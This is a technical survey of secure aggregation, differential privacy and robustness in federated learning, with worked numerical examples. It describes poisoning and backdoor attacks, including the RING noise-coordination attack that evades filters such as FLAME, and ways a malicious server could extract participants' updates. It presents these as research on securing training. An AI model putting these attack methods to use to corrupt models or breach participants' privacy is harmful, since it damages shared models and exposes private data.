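*ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) uses a single 256-bit commitment for an update of any length. In one version, ACORN-detect, the participants jointly prove that their masks cancel, and the server abandons the round if the proof fails, so a single attacker can block training. In the other, ACORN-robust, both participants in a pair commit to the mask they share, so a mismatch exposes cheating if at least one of them is honest. Two malicious partners could cover for each other, so participants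 must fix their secrets before they learn who their partners will be. The server then removes cheating participants over several rounds.

The table shows Bell and colleagues' figures for how much data each participant transfers for one sum, assuming that 5 per cent of participants disconnect and 5 per cent are malicious.

| Protocol | 100 participants, 10,000 entries | 1,000 participants, 262,144 entries |
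|---|---|---|
| No protection | 31 KB | 705 KB |
| Secure aggregation without checks | 45 KB | 1,030 KB |
| RoFL | Over 2 MB (extrapolated) | Over 51 MB |
| EIFFeL | 94 MB | 240 GB (extrapolated) |
| ACORN-detect | 47 KB | 1,032 KB |
| ACORN-robust | 365 KB | 1,350 KB |

The checks in ACORN-detect add almost no traffic, but they take time. A standard laptop needed just under 80 seconds to prove that the 250,000 entries of an update were within a limit. ACORN-robust's traffic rises to 14 MB in the larger setting if a third of participants disconnect and a third are malicious.

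A protocol called zPROBE saves work by checking only a random sample of entries. Bell and colleagues object that an attacker can corrupt a model by changing one or a few entries by a large amount. If the server checks 1 per cent of the entries, an attacker who changes only one has a 99 per cent chance of escaping detection.

### Armadillo step by step

Armadillo, a protocol by Ma and colleagues, needs fewer rounds than ACORN-robust. Like OPA, it works in two layers. The server first adds up the hidden updates, then uses a second, much smaller aggregation to obtain the sum of the keys.

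Each participant encrypts its update with a fresh random key:

encrypted update = M × key + noise + Δ × update

M is a public table of numbers and Δ is a large fixed number. In a toy version with single numbers, M is 7, Δ is 100 and the arithmetic is modulo 10,000.

| Participant | Update | Key | Noise | Encrypted update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 12 | 1 | 84 + 1 + 300 = 385 |
| B | 5 | 50 | −2 | 350 − 2 + 500 = 848 |
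| C | 4 | 31 | 2 | 217 + 2 + 400 = 619 |
| Sum | 12 | 93 | 1 | 1,852 |

If the server learns that the keys add up to 93, it subtracts 7 × 93 = 651 from 1,852 and gets 1,201. Rounding to the nearest hundred removes the noise and leaves 12 × 100, so the updates add up to 12. Without the noise, anyone who could guess a few hundred entries of a real update could solve for the key and decrypt the rest.

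A key has only 256 numbers, however long the update is, so adding up keys is much cheaper than adding up updates. A committee of randomly chosen participants helps with this in three rounds:

1. Every participant sends the server its encrypted update, its commitments and proofs, and shares of its key, which it encrypts for the committee members.
2. The server removes participants whose proofs fail and forwards the other participants' shares. Each committee member checks that its shares match the commitments and reports any that don't.
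3. The server tells the committee which further participants it has removed. Each member adds up the remaining shares and returns the total, from which the server reconstructs the sum of the keys.

Participants prove that the key they used to encrypt their update is the key they split into shares for the committee. Otherwise, C could encrypt its update with the key 31 but give the committee shares of 131, and the server would subtract 700 too much and get 5 instead of 12. Participants also prove that their noise is small, because C could otherwise use noise of 5,002 instead of 2 and raise the sum by 50.

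To prove that every entry is encrypted correctly, the participant multiplies the entries by 1, r, r² and so on, where r is a random number, and proves one equation about the total. This replaces thousands of separate proofs. For an update with 16,000 entries, a false encryption has about a 1 in 2^239 chance of passing this test.

The second-round reports deal with a participant that sends a valid share to one committee member and an invalid one to another. If each member ignored bad shares, the members would add up keys from different groups of participants, and their totals couldn't be combined correctly. A malicious member could make a false report to get an honest participant removed, so each report must include proof of what the share contains. If a few members return false totals, the server can still use error correction to find the correct sum. In the straight-line example of secret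 sharing, this is like having enough points to see which ones are off the line.

Armadillo always takes 3 rounds. ACORN-robust takes 6 plus a number that grows with the logarithm of the number of participants, for a total of 9 to 13 in the settings that Ma and colleagues examined. More rounds also mean longer waits for slow participants within each round, because the protocol can lose fewer of them each time. If it can tolerate 10 per cent of participants disconnecting in total, it can lose about 3.3 per cent per round with 3 rounds, but only 1.1 per cent with 9. In simulations with 1,000 participants, Armadillo finished in 37 to 55 seconds, compared with at least 203 to 341 seconds for ACORN-robust.

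In return, each participant does about 1.6 times as much computation as in ACORN-robust. Ma and colleagues estimated ACORN-robust's computation by counting its operations, because its authors had not implemented it. Armadillo also sends 32 bytes per entry, which would be 8.4 MB for 262,144 entries, about six times ACORN-robust's total in the table above.

Armadillo's main settings allow for at most 5 per cent of participants being malicious and at most 5 per cent disconnecting. With these settings, the committee has 512 members, and up to 75 of them can collude with the server without learning anyone's key. If both rates are 10 per cent, the committee needs 832 members. Armadillo packs all 256 numbers of a key into one set of shares, so a committee must always have more than 255 members, and a group of ten hospitals could not use it without changes.

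Ma and colleagues tested updates of up to about 16,000 entries, the largest of which took a participant 15 seconds on one core of a recent Apple computer. An update to the digit-recognition network with 1,663,370 parameters is about a hundred times larger. If the time grew in proportion, each participant would need about 25 minutes per round.

### What a norm bound achieves

A proven norm limit restrains attackers in the same way as clipping. If ten of 1,000 equally weighted participants are malicious and the limit is 1, they can shift the average by at most 0.01 per round. Over 1,000 rounds, they can shift it by up to 10 if they always push in the same direction. In a weighted average, the limit has to apply to each update after it is weighted, or an attacker could gain influence by exaggerating how many examples it has.

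Lycklama and colleagues tested whether norm limits stop backdoors. In each round, the server picked 30 of 3,383 participants for handwritten digits or 40 of 100 for CIFAR-10, and the attacker controlled one of them. An attacker who took part in only one round could plant a backdoor by magnifying its update 30 or 100 times. Norm limits of 4 for digits and 5 for CIFAR-10 stopped this attack, even when the attacker adapted to them.

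An attacker who took part in every round was harder to stop, and the result depended on the images it targeted. For common images, such as ordinary sevens that the attacker wanted the model to read as ones, limits of 1 for digits and 5 for CIFAR-10 prevented the backdoor with hardly any loss of accuracy. Honest participants had plenty of similar images, so their training outweighed the attacker's small updates. The limits did much less against edge-case backdoors, such as those for sevens written in the European style or Southwest Airlines planes. An update that plants such a backdoor can stay within the limit, and the proof that it is short will then be valid.

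The limit is also hard to set. Ma and colleagues cite an experiment in which a limit at the 90th percentile of honest updates' norms almost eliminated attacks that rely on magnified updates. Under secure aggregation, the server doesn't see those norms, so it has to estimate them from test data or ask participants to report them. This limit would also shrink one honest update in ten, which would probably affect participants with unusual data the most.

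### Two servers that must not collude

With two servers, participants can split their updates instead of masking them. In the example with arithmetic modulo 100, A can split its 3 into 58 and 45 and send one number to each server. If B splits its 5 into 20 and 85, and C splits its 4 into 71 and 33, the first server's total is 49 and the second's is 63. These add up to 112, which is 12 modulo 100, and neither server learns any participant's input.

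Prio, published in 2017, uses this method. Participants split both their input and a proof that it is valid, and the servers check the proof together. Both servers must process every entry of every update. ELSA, a later protocol, also has the servers check inputs jointly. It protects honest participants' updates even if one server is malicious. But if a check fails, the honest server cannot tell whether a participant sent bad data or the other server misreported the result, so a malicious server could get honest participants blamed.

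*TAPAS* (Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou, 2026) divides the work unequally between two servers. Each participant encrypts its update with the same kind of formula as in Armadillo, then sends the encrypted update to a large server and the key to a small one. In the toy example, the large server receives 385, 848 and 619. The small server receives 12, 50 and 31, and passes on only their sum, 93. The servers first have to agree on which participants to include, because including a participant's key without the matching update, or the reverse, would make the result wrong.

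For updates with 262,144 entries, the paper reports that TAPAS was 93 times as fast as Prio and 17.5 times as fast as ELSA. The small server receives only short keys, so a laptop could do its job in most versions, which makes it easier to find an independent organisation to run it. But in one version that protects against malicious servers, the small server's computation grows with the length of the updates, according to the paper's analysis. The simplest version has no protection against malicious participants. The others add proofs that each update's norm is within a limit, and the strongest can also identify which server or participant broke the rules.

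None of these protocols protects anyone if the two servers collude. They can combine A's encrypted update with A's key to calculate 385 − 7 × 12 = 301 and read off A's update of 3. Ma and colleagues argue that a company running both servers can rarely keep them properly separate, and that involving an outside partner adds engineering work and operational risks.

### Robust rules on encrypted updates

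Two servers can also check the direction of an update, as well as its size. ShieldFL compares the direction of each encrypted update with that of a reference, such as the previous round's combined update, and gives less weight to updates that look malicious. The first server adds the same random noise to the update and the reference, then the second server decrypts and compares them. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Scheme with Mitigating Model Poisoning Attacks* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) shows that using the same noise for both leaks the updates.

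Suppose the reference is (1, 1), hospital B's update is (1, 2) and the noise is (40, 17). The second server decrypts (41, 18) and (41, 19), subtracts the first from the second and learns that B's update differs from the reference by (0, 1). It can do this for every participant. All participants receive the previous round's combined update, so the second server needs only one accomplice among them to recover everyone's updates in full. Wu and colleagues report that two similar schemes, PEFL and LSFL, also leaked private data to their servers.

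They argue that ShieldFL cannot use different noise for the two vectors, because the comparison would then give the wrong answer. This seems mistaken. Suppose the numbers to multiply are 3 and 5, and the noise added to them is 10 and 20. The second server calculates 13 × 25 = 325. The first server knows the noise and holds the numbers in encrypted form, so it can subtract 20 × 3, 10 × 5 and 10 × 20 without decrypting anything, which leaves the correct product, 15.

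Wu and colleagues' own solution uses a more powerful form of encryption, which lets the first server multiply encrypted updates directly and add noise only to the results. They say updates stay private even if one server is malicious, although the combined model may then be wrong. But the first server still learns how similar each update is to the reference. If it secretly replaced the reference with a vector that is 1 in one position and 0 everywhere else, the similarity would apparently reveal the update's value in that position.

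Functional encryption makes robust rules possible with a single server. The server gets a key that reveals only the result of one particular calculation on the encrypted data. In *SRFed* (Lu, 2026), that calculation measures how far each layer of a participant's model extends in the direction of the same layer of the shared model. The server then clusters the participants by these measurements and leaves out those that look malicious.

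Reducing a whole layer to one number hides some changes to it. If the recovery model at (10, 20) were one layer, an attacker could add any multiple of (2, −1) without changing the measurement, because 10 × 2 − 20 × 1 = 0. The attacks that Lu considers, flipped labels and random noise, don't exploit this.

Cai, Han and Meng (2025) argue in *VFEFL* that existing robust rules are either too weak against adaptive attackers or too complicated for fast zero-knowledge proofs, so they designed a simpler one. As in FLTrust, the server needs its own clean dataset. Participants prove that they have encrypted their models correctly and supplied the right pieces of the decryption key, so an attacker cannot ruin the round with a false key. At least two participants must be honest, because attackers could isolate a single honest contribution by subtracting their own from the total.

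### Which server the privacy proofs cover

All these protocols assume that some participants are malicious, but they make very different assumptions about the server:

| Protocol | Server that its privacy claim covers |
|---|---|
| RoFL and ACORN-detect | Malicious, though Ma and colleagues dispute this |
| ACORN-robust, Armadillo, SRFed and VFEFL | Honest-but-curious |
| Prio | Two honest-but-curious servers, according to Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou |
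| ELSA | One of the two may be malicious |
| TAPAS | Honest-but-curious or malicious, depending on the version |
| Wu and colleagues' scheme | One of the two may be malicious |

The dispute over RoFL and ACORN-detect concerns how cryptographers prove privacy. They usually describe a simulator, a hypothetical program that is given only the final sum but can produce messages that look just like the real ones. If such a program exists, the real messages reveal nothing beyond the sum.

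A malicious server makes simulation harder, because the server can see the masked updates before deciding whose to include. The simulator therefore has to send masked updates before it knows what sum they must produce. Suppose it sends 30 on behalf of A, and A's input later has to be 3. A's mask must then have been 27. In earlier protocols, the simulator can set the mask to 27 afterwards, because the proof treats the function that generates the masks as perfectly random and lets the simulator choose any output that nobody has seen yet.

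Input checks remove this freedom. Alongside the 30, A now sends a commitment to its mask and a proof that the mask came from the right function. If the simulator committed to a mask of 60, the commitment prevents it from changing the mask to 27 later. Ma and colleagues conclude that the usual proof fails for RoFL and ACORN-detect unless the simulator has a secret way to alter commitments, and that neither paper gives a formal proof that avoids the problem. Bell and colleagues, however, say that they prove their protocols secure.

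Ma and colleagues point out a gap in the proofs, but they don't show how a malicious server could extract an update from either protocol. They also say their argument doesn't rule out other protocols that combine input checks with protection against malicious servers.

The danger is more concrete for ACORN-robust and Armadillo. When ACORN-robust's server identifies a participant as a cheat, it collects all of that participant's masks to remove the participant's contribution. A malicious server could falsely accuse an honest participant, collect the masks and read the update. Bell and colleagues acknowledge this risk. Ma and colleagues suggest requiring the server to prove its accusations, which would take more communication.

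Armadillo has a similar weakness in its second round. A malicious server could forward an honest participant's shares with the wrong commitments. Honest committee members would report a mismatch, and their reports would reveal the shares. With enough shares, the server could reconstruct the participant's key and decrypt its update.

Bell and colleagues' proofs also assume that the server sends everyone the same model. Armadillo can enforce this by having participants send a hash of the model they received to the committee, which excludes anyone whose hash differs from the majority's. TAPAS can calculate the public table M from the model, so updates based on different models don't decrypt to a meaningful sum.

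## Differential privacy and its cost when participants may be malicious

Secure aggregation releases a sum that can still reveal some of the data behind it, and so can the finished model. Differential privacy limits this by adding random noise, so the result looks much the same with or without any one person's data.

### What epsilon and delta promise

Let M be a training method that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one person's data. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

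probability that M(D) is in S ≤ e^ε × probability that M(D′) is in S + δ

Under differential privacy, including one person's data can make any outcome at most e^ε times as likely, apart from a small extra probability δ. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the training data included a certain patient. Ignoring δ, seeing the model can raise this estimate to at most 73 per cent if ε is 1, and to at most 99.995 per cent if ε is 10.

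The guarantee depends on what counts as one person's data. D and D′ differ in a single record under record-level privacy, and in everything one participant holds under participant-level privacy. If a phone owner typed 20 of the training messages and each message has a record-level ε of 1, the guarantee for all 20 together weakens to an ε of 20. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) therefore uses participant-level privacy, which covers all of a user's training examples at once. Hospitals usually want to protect patients rather than hide whether a hospital took part, so record-level privacy suits them better, provided each patient has only one record.

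### Clipping, noise and who adds it

No fixed amount of noise can hide an update of unlimited size, so differentially private training starts by clipping. It then adds Gaussian noise, which follows the bell curve:

noisy average = (1/n) × (sum of clipped updates + noise)

The noise added to each entry of the summed updates has a standard deviation of z × C, where C is the clipping limit and z is the noise multiplier. After clipping to a limit of 2.5, the three hospitals' updates have an unweighted average of (0.67, 0.33). If z is 1, the noise in this average has a standard deviation of 0.83 per entry, which is larger than either entry. With 1,000 hospitals, it would be 0.0025. Participant-level privacy is therefore practical for large groups of phones but nearly useless for three hospitals.

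Every round in which a participant takes part reveals a little more about its data. A common way to keep count is zero-concentrated differential privacy, or zCDP, which measures the loss as a number ρ. With independent noise in each round, one round costs 1/(2z²), and the costs add up. If z is 10, a participant that joins 20 rounds has a total ρ of 0.1. A standard formula converts this to ε:

ε = ρ + 2 × √(ρ × ln(1/δ))

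For a δ of 10^-10, the result is about 3.1.

Either the server or the participants can add the noise. In central differential privacy, the server adds it once, to the sum of the participants' updates. This protects people from anyone who sees the model, but not from the server. In local differential privacy, each participant adds enough noise to protect its own update before sending it, so nobody has to trust the server.

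Local noise reduces accuracy much more than noise added by a trusted server. Suppose the sum needs noise with a standard deviation of 1 to hide one participant, and there are 10,000 participants. A trusted server adds this noise once, so the noise in the average has a standard deviation of 1/10,000 = 0.0001. If every participant adds the same amount, the noise partly cancels, but its standard deviation in the sum is still √10,000 = 100. In the average, that is 0.01, or 100 times as much as with a trusted server. Reducing it to 0.0001 would take 100 million participants. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) describes participant-level local privacy as impractical for phones for this reason.

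In distributed differential privacy, each participant adds a small amount of noise to its update, and secure aggregation lets the server see only the sum. If 10,000 participants each add independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of 1.

| Version | Noise each participant adds | Noise in the average | Protection from the server |
|---|---|---|---|
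| Central | None | 0.0001 | None |
| Local | 1 | 0.01 | Yes, whatever the others do |
| Distributed | 0.01 | 0.0001 | Yes, if secure aggregation works and enough others add their noise |

Google's older system used distributed noise in some of its training, according to Daly and colleagues. But *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) reports that models trained this way have been less accurate than those trained with central noise. It also calls fake participants a major unsolved problem. If the server fills 99 of 100 places with fakes that add no noise, the one real participant is protected by only a tenth of the intended noise. Real participants that disconnect or add no noise weaken the protection in the same way, so every participant has to add extra noise in advance.

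### Epsilon in production

Most published values for trained models come from Google's Gboard keyboard. In *Advances in private training for production on-device language models*, Xu and Zhang (2024) describe an ε of about 10 as reasonable for machine learning and an ε of 1 as strong. They report participant-level values between 0.994 and 13.69 for more than 30 Gboard models. Daly and colleagues give newer figures in ρ, which the table converts to ε with the formula above. The formula slightly overstates ε. For the first Spanish model, which had a ρ of 0.81, it gives 9.4, while Xu and Zhang report 8.9.

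| Gboard model | ε at δ = 10^-10 |
|---|---|
| Spanish in Spain, 2022 | 8.9 |
| Spanish in Spain, 2024 | 3.42 |
| Portuguese in Brazil, 2024 | 0.994 |
| Weakest guarantee among the 2024 models | 13.69 |
| English, production model in a 2026 comparison | About 8.3 (ρ = 0.641) |
| English, trained on Google's new system, 2026 | About 4.7 (ρ = 0.215) |

The new English model kept typing speed and the rate of corrections steady in a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group. Daly and colleagues describe its privacy budget as three times smaller. That is true of ρ, but ε falls by a factor of only about 1.8. The Brazilian model from 2024 has a much stronger privacy guarantee.

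Large populations make such values possible. In Brazil, more than 12,000 devices took part in each round, and no device took part more than twice in 2,000 rounds. Daly and colleagues show how much limiting participation reduces the noise needed for an English model trained for 5,000 rounds. In the older system, a device could take part up to eight times, so reaching a ρ of 0.232 would have required a noise multiplier of 9.54. The new system limited each device to three rounds, spaced further apart, and needed a multiplier of only 5.16.

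With an ε of 13.69, the odds in an observer's guess can grow almost 900,000-fold, which is hardly a limit. Xu and Zhang point to research suggesting that models may be more private in practice than these worst-case figures imply. The figures also depend on the server being honest, because it added the noise in these models.

A Google system for discovering new words shows how much this assumption can matter. *Private federated discovery of out-of-vocabulary words for Gboard* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) reports an ε of 0.315 for the published US English results, with noise added on the phones and anonymous aggregation. In *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics*, Google Research says that its earlier method, which also added noise on the phones, gave a weaker guarantee against a server that looked at individual uploads, with an ε of 10 per device per day.

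### Noise both weakens and hides an attack

Participant-level differential privacy also limits poisoning, because it bounds the effect of each participant's updates on the model, including those of a malicious participant. Suppose a backdoor would appear by chance with a probability of 1 per cent, and ε is 0.5. Leaving δ aside, k attackers can multiply this probability by at most e^(kε), so one attacker can raise it to at most 1.6 per cent and five attackers to 12 per cent. For ten attackers the formula gives 148 per cent, so the guarantee no longer limits them. With an ε of 8.9, the bound exceeds 100 per cent even for one attacker. At the values of ε used in production, any protection against poisoning therefore comes from the practical effects of clipping and noise, which the server must apply rather than the participants.

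Noise that participants add themselves also makes malicious updates harder to find. In a network with 431,080 parameters, noise with a standard deviation of only 0.01 per entry has a norm of about 6.6. If the updates themselves have a norm of 1, the distance between any two noisy updates consists mostly of noise. Krum and most clustering methods depend on these distances or on the angles between updates.

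*Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how attackers could exploit this. In the main experiments, 30 of 120 participants took part in each round and a fifth of those were malicious. Honest participants clipped their gradients and added noise for record-level privacy, with an ε of 5 for handwritten digits and tweets, and 20 for two sets of colour images. The server used one of six defences.

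The attackers could add the required noise, which weakened their backdoor, or leave it out, which made them easier to spot. In RING, the paper's own attack, they coordinate their noise so that each update looks honest but most of the noise cancels when the server combines the updates. The table gives the backdoor's success rate on handwritten digits for two of the defences. Because there are ten digits, a rate of about 10 per cent means the backdoor has failed.

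| What the attackers do | No defence | DeepSight | FLAME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the required noise | 97% | 96% | 69% |
| Leave it out | 100% | 11% | 11% |
| Coordinate it (RING) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

FLAME kept only 2 per cent of malicious updates when the attackers left out the required noise. Against RING, it kept 92 per cent of malicious updates but only 44 per cent of honest ones. Averaged over all datasets and defences, RING's backdoors worked 90.3 per cent of the time, compared with 57.5 per cent when attackers added the noise and 51.9 per cent when they left it out.

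RING did worse at an ε of 10, where honest participants add less noise to hide the attack. Its success on digits fell to between 11 and 14 per cent against FLAME, Krum and another filter called FreqFed. Two attackers were also too few in some tests. On digits, for example, the defence MESAS held their success to 4 per cent. The results on tweets are weak evidence because the models were right only about 55 to 65 per cent of the time when choosing between two answers.

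None of the countermeasures that Li and colleagues examined was satisfactory. Extra noise from the server cut the backdoor's success from 99.9 to 42.5 per cent, but it also cut the model's ordinary accuracy from 88.2 to 11.2 per cent. Discarding updates at random hurt the model more than it hurt the attack. A strict deadline might exclude attackers because they need time to coordinate, but in the paper's example coordination takes less than a second, and the time honest devices take to respond varies by more than that.

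The attack depends on participants adding noise themselves, so it doesn't apply to systems like Gboard's, where the server adds the noise. Under secure aggregation, attackers don't need to disguise their updates, because the server cannot inspect individual updates.

### The three-way trade-off

A better filter could still help, but only up to a point. *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) proves a limit for any training method that is both private from the server and robust to malicious participants.

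There are n participants with m records each, and up to f of them, fewer than half, are malicious. The model has d parameters. The server is honest-but-curious, so everything that an honest participant exchanges with it must be (ε, δ)-differentially private at record level. The error is the expected gap between the finished model's loss on the honest participants' data and the lowest loss possible. Up to constants and logarithms, no method can guarantee an error below

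d/(ε² n m²) + (f/n) × 1/(ε² m²) + (f/n) × G²

| Term | What it measures | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| d/(ε² n m²) | The cost of privacy without attackers | More participants, more records each or weaker privacy |
| (f/n) × 1/(ε² m²) | The extra cost of having both privacy and robustness | A smaller share of attackers, more records each or weaker privacy |
| (f/n) × G² | The cost of attackers when honest data differ | A smaller share of attackers or more similar data |

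The middle term is the new one. If a tenth of the participants are malicious, recruiting more participants in the same proportions doesn't reduce it. But it is only f/d times the first term, so with ten attackers (f) and a network of 431,080 parameters (d), the error from privacy alone is about 43,000 times as large. In theory, making a private system robust adds very little error when the model is large.

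The usual robust rules don't get close to this ideal. The guarantees for the median have an extra factor of d in the middle term, which makes that term f times the first instead of f/d times. The extra factor appears because these guarantees depend on the total spread of an update across all d directions. Noise adds only a little spread in each direction, but the total is large.

The proof of the middle term uses a robust training method to estimate the average of one private dataset. Suppose there are ten participants, two of whom may be malicious, and each record is a number between −1 and 1. One participant holds the private dataset, two hold only −1s, and the other seven hold only 1s. Any two participants could be malicious, so the method's answer has to work for every possible group of eight honest ones.

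If the private average is 0.2 and the method outputs 0.7, the output is 0.5 from the private average but 1.7 from the two participants with −1s. If it outputs −0.5, the output is 0.7 from the private average but 1.5 from the seven with 1s. Whatever the output, at least two other participants are at least as far from it as the private dataset is, so a large error on the private dataset would mean a large error for some group that might be the honest one. This limits the error on the private dataset to about (n − f)/(f + 1) times the method's guaranteed error, or 8/3 times here. By an older theorem, no private method can estimate the average of m records with a squared error much below 1/(ε² m²). Dividing this bound by (n − f)/(f + 1) gives the middle term.

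For the first term, the proof gives all n participants a copy of the same dataset. The method then uses that dataset n times, which raises its ε by a factor of about √n. Putting this larger ε into the known limit for a single dataset, d/(ε² m²), gives d/(ε² n m²).

The theorem applies only when ε is very small. With 100 participants holding 1,000 records each, ε can be at most about 0.007, far below any value in use. According to the paper, another proof technique would remove this condition and weaken the bound only slightly.

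The paper also gives a method that matches the bound up to a logarithmic factor, for problems whose error has a single, well-defined lowest point. Participants clip their gradients, add noise and send running averages. The server checks every possible group of n − f participants, finds the one whose updates vary least in the direction where they vary most, and averages that group's updates. With 100 participants and ten attackers, the server must compare about 17 trillion groups.

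The conflict between privacy and robustness also depends on the server being untrusted. The paper cites work showing that the two reinforce each other when a trusted server adds the noise.

### CafCor

The 2023 theorem assumes that participants can communicate only with the server, so they cannot coordinate their noise. Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants*, drop this assumption. In their method, CafCor, every pair of participants shares a secret seed that the server doesn't know. Each round then has five steps:

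1. The server sends out the current model.
2. Each participant calculates the average gradient for a batch of its data and clips it.
3. It adds a little noise of its own. For every other participant, it also generates noise from their shared seed, which one of the two adds and the other subtracts.
4. It updates a running average of its noisy gradients and sends that to the server.
5. The server combines what it receives with a filter called CAF and changes the model.

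Suppose participants A, B and C have the gradients 3, 5 and 4. Their individual noise values are 0.1, −0.2 and 0.3, and the noise shared by each pair is 2 for A and B, −1 for A and C, and 3 for B and C.

| Participant | Gradient | Own noise | Shared noise | Sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.1 | +2 − 1 | 4.1 |
| B | 5 | −0.2 | −2 + 3 | 5.8 |
| C | 4 | 0.3 | +1 − 3 | 2.3 |
| Sum | 12 | 0.2 | 0 | 12.2 |

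The shared noise cancels out like the masks in secure aggregation, but it is much smaller, so it blurs each gradient without hiding it completely. The server would still detect it if C sent 500.

CAF gives every update a weight of 1 and then repeats the following steps. It calculates the weighted average and finds the direction in which the updates spread most. It scores each update by its squared distance from the average in that direction, and multiplies its weight by

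1 − score / highest score

The weight of the most extreme update therefore drops to zero, and the other updates lose weight in proportion to their scores. CAF stops when the weights add up to less than n − 2f. It then returns the average from the step at which the weighted updates had the smallest spread in their widest direction.

With f = 1 and the updates 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.2 and −20 from the earlier example, the first average is −3.16, and −20 has by far the highest score. CAF reduces its weight to 0 and the other four weights to about 0.94 each. The second average is 1.05, with a tiny spread. After another reduction, the weights add up to about 1.7, which is less than the limit of 3, so CAF stops and returns 1.05, the average of the honest updates.

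CAF needs at most 2f repetitions, so it avoids searching through trillions of groups. Its guarantee depends on the honest updates' spread in the direction where they vary most, rather than on their total spread, so noise in many parameters harms it less than it harms the median.

### What the shared secrets gain

In CafCor, each update the server sees contains about as much noise as local privacy would require, but most of that noise cancels when the updates are summed. The table shows how the squared error caused by noise grows, up to constants and logarithms, when ε applies to whole participants. The last column gives the error relative to that with a trusted server, for 100 participants, ten of them malicious.

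| Method | Error from noise | Relative size |
|---|---|---|
| Central, trusted server | d/(n² ε²) | 1 |
| CafCor | (f + 1) × d/(n² ε²) | 11 |
| Local | d/(n ε²) | 100 |

The factor f + 1 appears because malicious participants need not add their half of the noise they share with honest participants, so the honest half stays in the sum. With a fixed share of attackers, the advantage over local privacy therefore stops growing as more participants join. If a tenth of the participants are malicious, CafCor's squared error is about a tenth of the squared error under local privacy, whether there are 100 participants or 10,000. Its full error bound also includes two terms for attackers, f/(n ε²) and a term for differences between honest participants' data. The shared secrets reduce the error due to privacy alone, which is the largest part of the bound for a big model. The 2023 bound is for privacy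 of single records, so the two results cannot be compared directly.

Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan tested CafCor with 100 participants, including five or ten attackers that used the method from *A Little Is Enough*. All honest participants had similar data, and training lasted only 30 rounds. With five attackers that didn't share their secrets with the server, CafCor reached 83 per cent accuracy on MNIST (handwritten digits) and 72 per cent on Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing). Ordinary training with a trusted server and no attackers was equally accurate. When the attackers gave the server their secrets, CafCor's accuracy fell by 8 percentage points on MNIST and hardly at all on Fashion-MNIST. Accuracy fell further with ten attackers. Ordinary training with local noise barely reached 30 per cent.

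These results compare the methods fairly, but they don't show that CafCor gives useful privacy. The participant-level ε was 26.4 or 27.8 on MNIST and 39.6 on Fashion-MNIST, two to three times the highest Gboard value. Because ε is an exponent, the definition at 26.4 allows one participant's data to make an outcome almost 300 billion times as likely. A group of 100 participants may be too small for strong participant-level privacy at this accuracy.

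Another experiment compared CAF with other rules in groups of 10 honest participants and up to 5 attackers, with a trusted server and a record-level ε of 13.7. When attackers flipped labels, CAF reached about 90 per cent accuracy on both datasets, nearly the same as without an attack. The median, the trimmed mean and a related rule reached just above 50 per cent at best. MultiKrum matched CAF against flipped labels on Fashion-MNIST but did much worse when attackers reversed the signs of their gradients.

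None of the four attacks in these tests is like RING, which appeared later. CafCor's honest participants send noise that cancels in pairs, so attackers who coordinate their noise would be hard to tell apart from them. CAF's guarantee covers every attack, but the error it allows grows with the noise in the honest updates.

### Dropout, collusion and altered models

CafCor's noise cancels only if everyone responds. If C disconnects in the example, A and B send 4.1 and 5.8. These add up to 9.9, while their gradients add up to 8, because the noise they share with C remains. Secure aggregation has a recovery step for this, but CafCor's algorithm doesn't, and it requires every participant to take part in every round. A missing participant leaves about as much noise as a malicious one that doesn't add its half. Privacy doesn't suffer, but accuracy could fall considerably if 5 per cent of phones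 fail in each round.

Generating the shared noise also takes a lot of computation in large groups. With 10,000 participants there are nearly 50 million pairs, and in every round each participant would have to generate 9,999 lists of noise, each as long as the model. CafCor is therefore better suited to a few dozen identified organisations with reliable connections than to phones.

The privacy theorem holds even if all f malicious participants give their secrets to the server, as long as f is less than half of all participants. If at least one of them keeps its secrets, honest participants can leave out their own separate noise, because the server cannot remove the noise they share with that participant. But a server that fills most of the places with fake participants violates the limit on f and can remove all the noise from a real participant's update except that participant's own small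 noise. CafCor therefore needs verified identities and keys, as secure aggregation does.

A server that alters the model easily defeats central differential privacy, since it sees the updates before adding any noise. Local noise protects participants much better, because each participant clips its gradient and adds noise regardless of the model it receives. Parameters that isolate one record therefore cannot push that record's influence above the clipping limit. The same reasoning suggests that CafCor would resist altered models, but its theorem covers only a server that follows the protocol.

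Distributed noise also limits the attack in which a server sends one participant a normal model and everyone else a model that produces zero gradients. The others' gradients vanish from the sum, but their noise still masks the target's gradient. This defense works only if the participants' own software clips the gradients, adds the noise and stops after an agreed number of rounds. A server that also supplies the training program could leave out all of these steps.

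## Spreading or replacing trust in the server

Participants can rely less on the server's honesty if they can check which code handles their data, verify the server's arithmetic or train without a server. Some designs, such as Prio and TAPAS, spread trust by splitting the work between two servers that don't collude. Others shift trust to a chip maker, public records, the other participants or the courts.

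### How attestation works

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected part of a processor that encrypts its memory and can prove to outsiders which code it is running. If participants encrypt their updates so that only this code can read them, the code can compare the updates, clip them or run Krum, all of which secure aggregation prevents. It can then release only the combined result.

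The proof is called attestation. In the design that *Confidential Federated Computations* sets out for Google, it works roughly as follows:

1. Google publishes the source code and build instructions. Anyone can compile the code and calculate its hash.
2. When the server starts, the processor hashes the first program it loads. That program hashes the next one before starting it, and so on up to the application.
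3. The application creates a public and a private key, and keeps the private key in protected memory. A chain of signatures, starting with the processor's own, ties the public key to the hashes.
4. The phone checks the signatures. On AMD processors, each chip signs with a unique key, and certificates link that key to AMD, according to *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (2026).
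5. The phone compares the hashes with the ones it accepts. If everything matches, it encrypts its data with the public key and uploads it.

The application in step 3 is a key service. Each upload carries an access policy that lists the programs allowed to process it. The key service gives decryption keys only to those programs, and only after it has also checked their attestation. In the training system that Daly and colleagues describe, the policy contains the whole Python training program.

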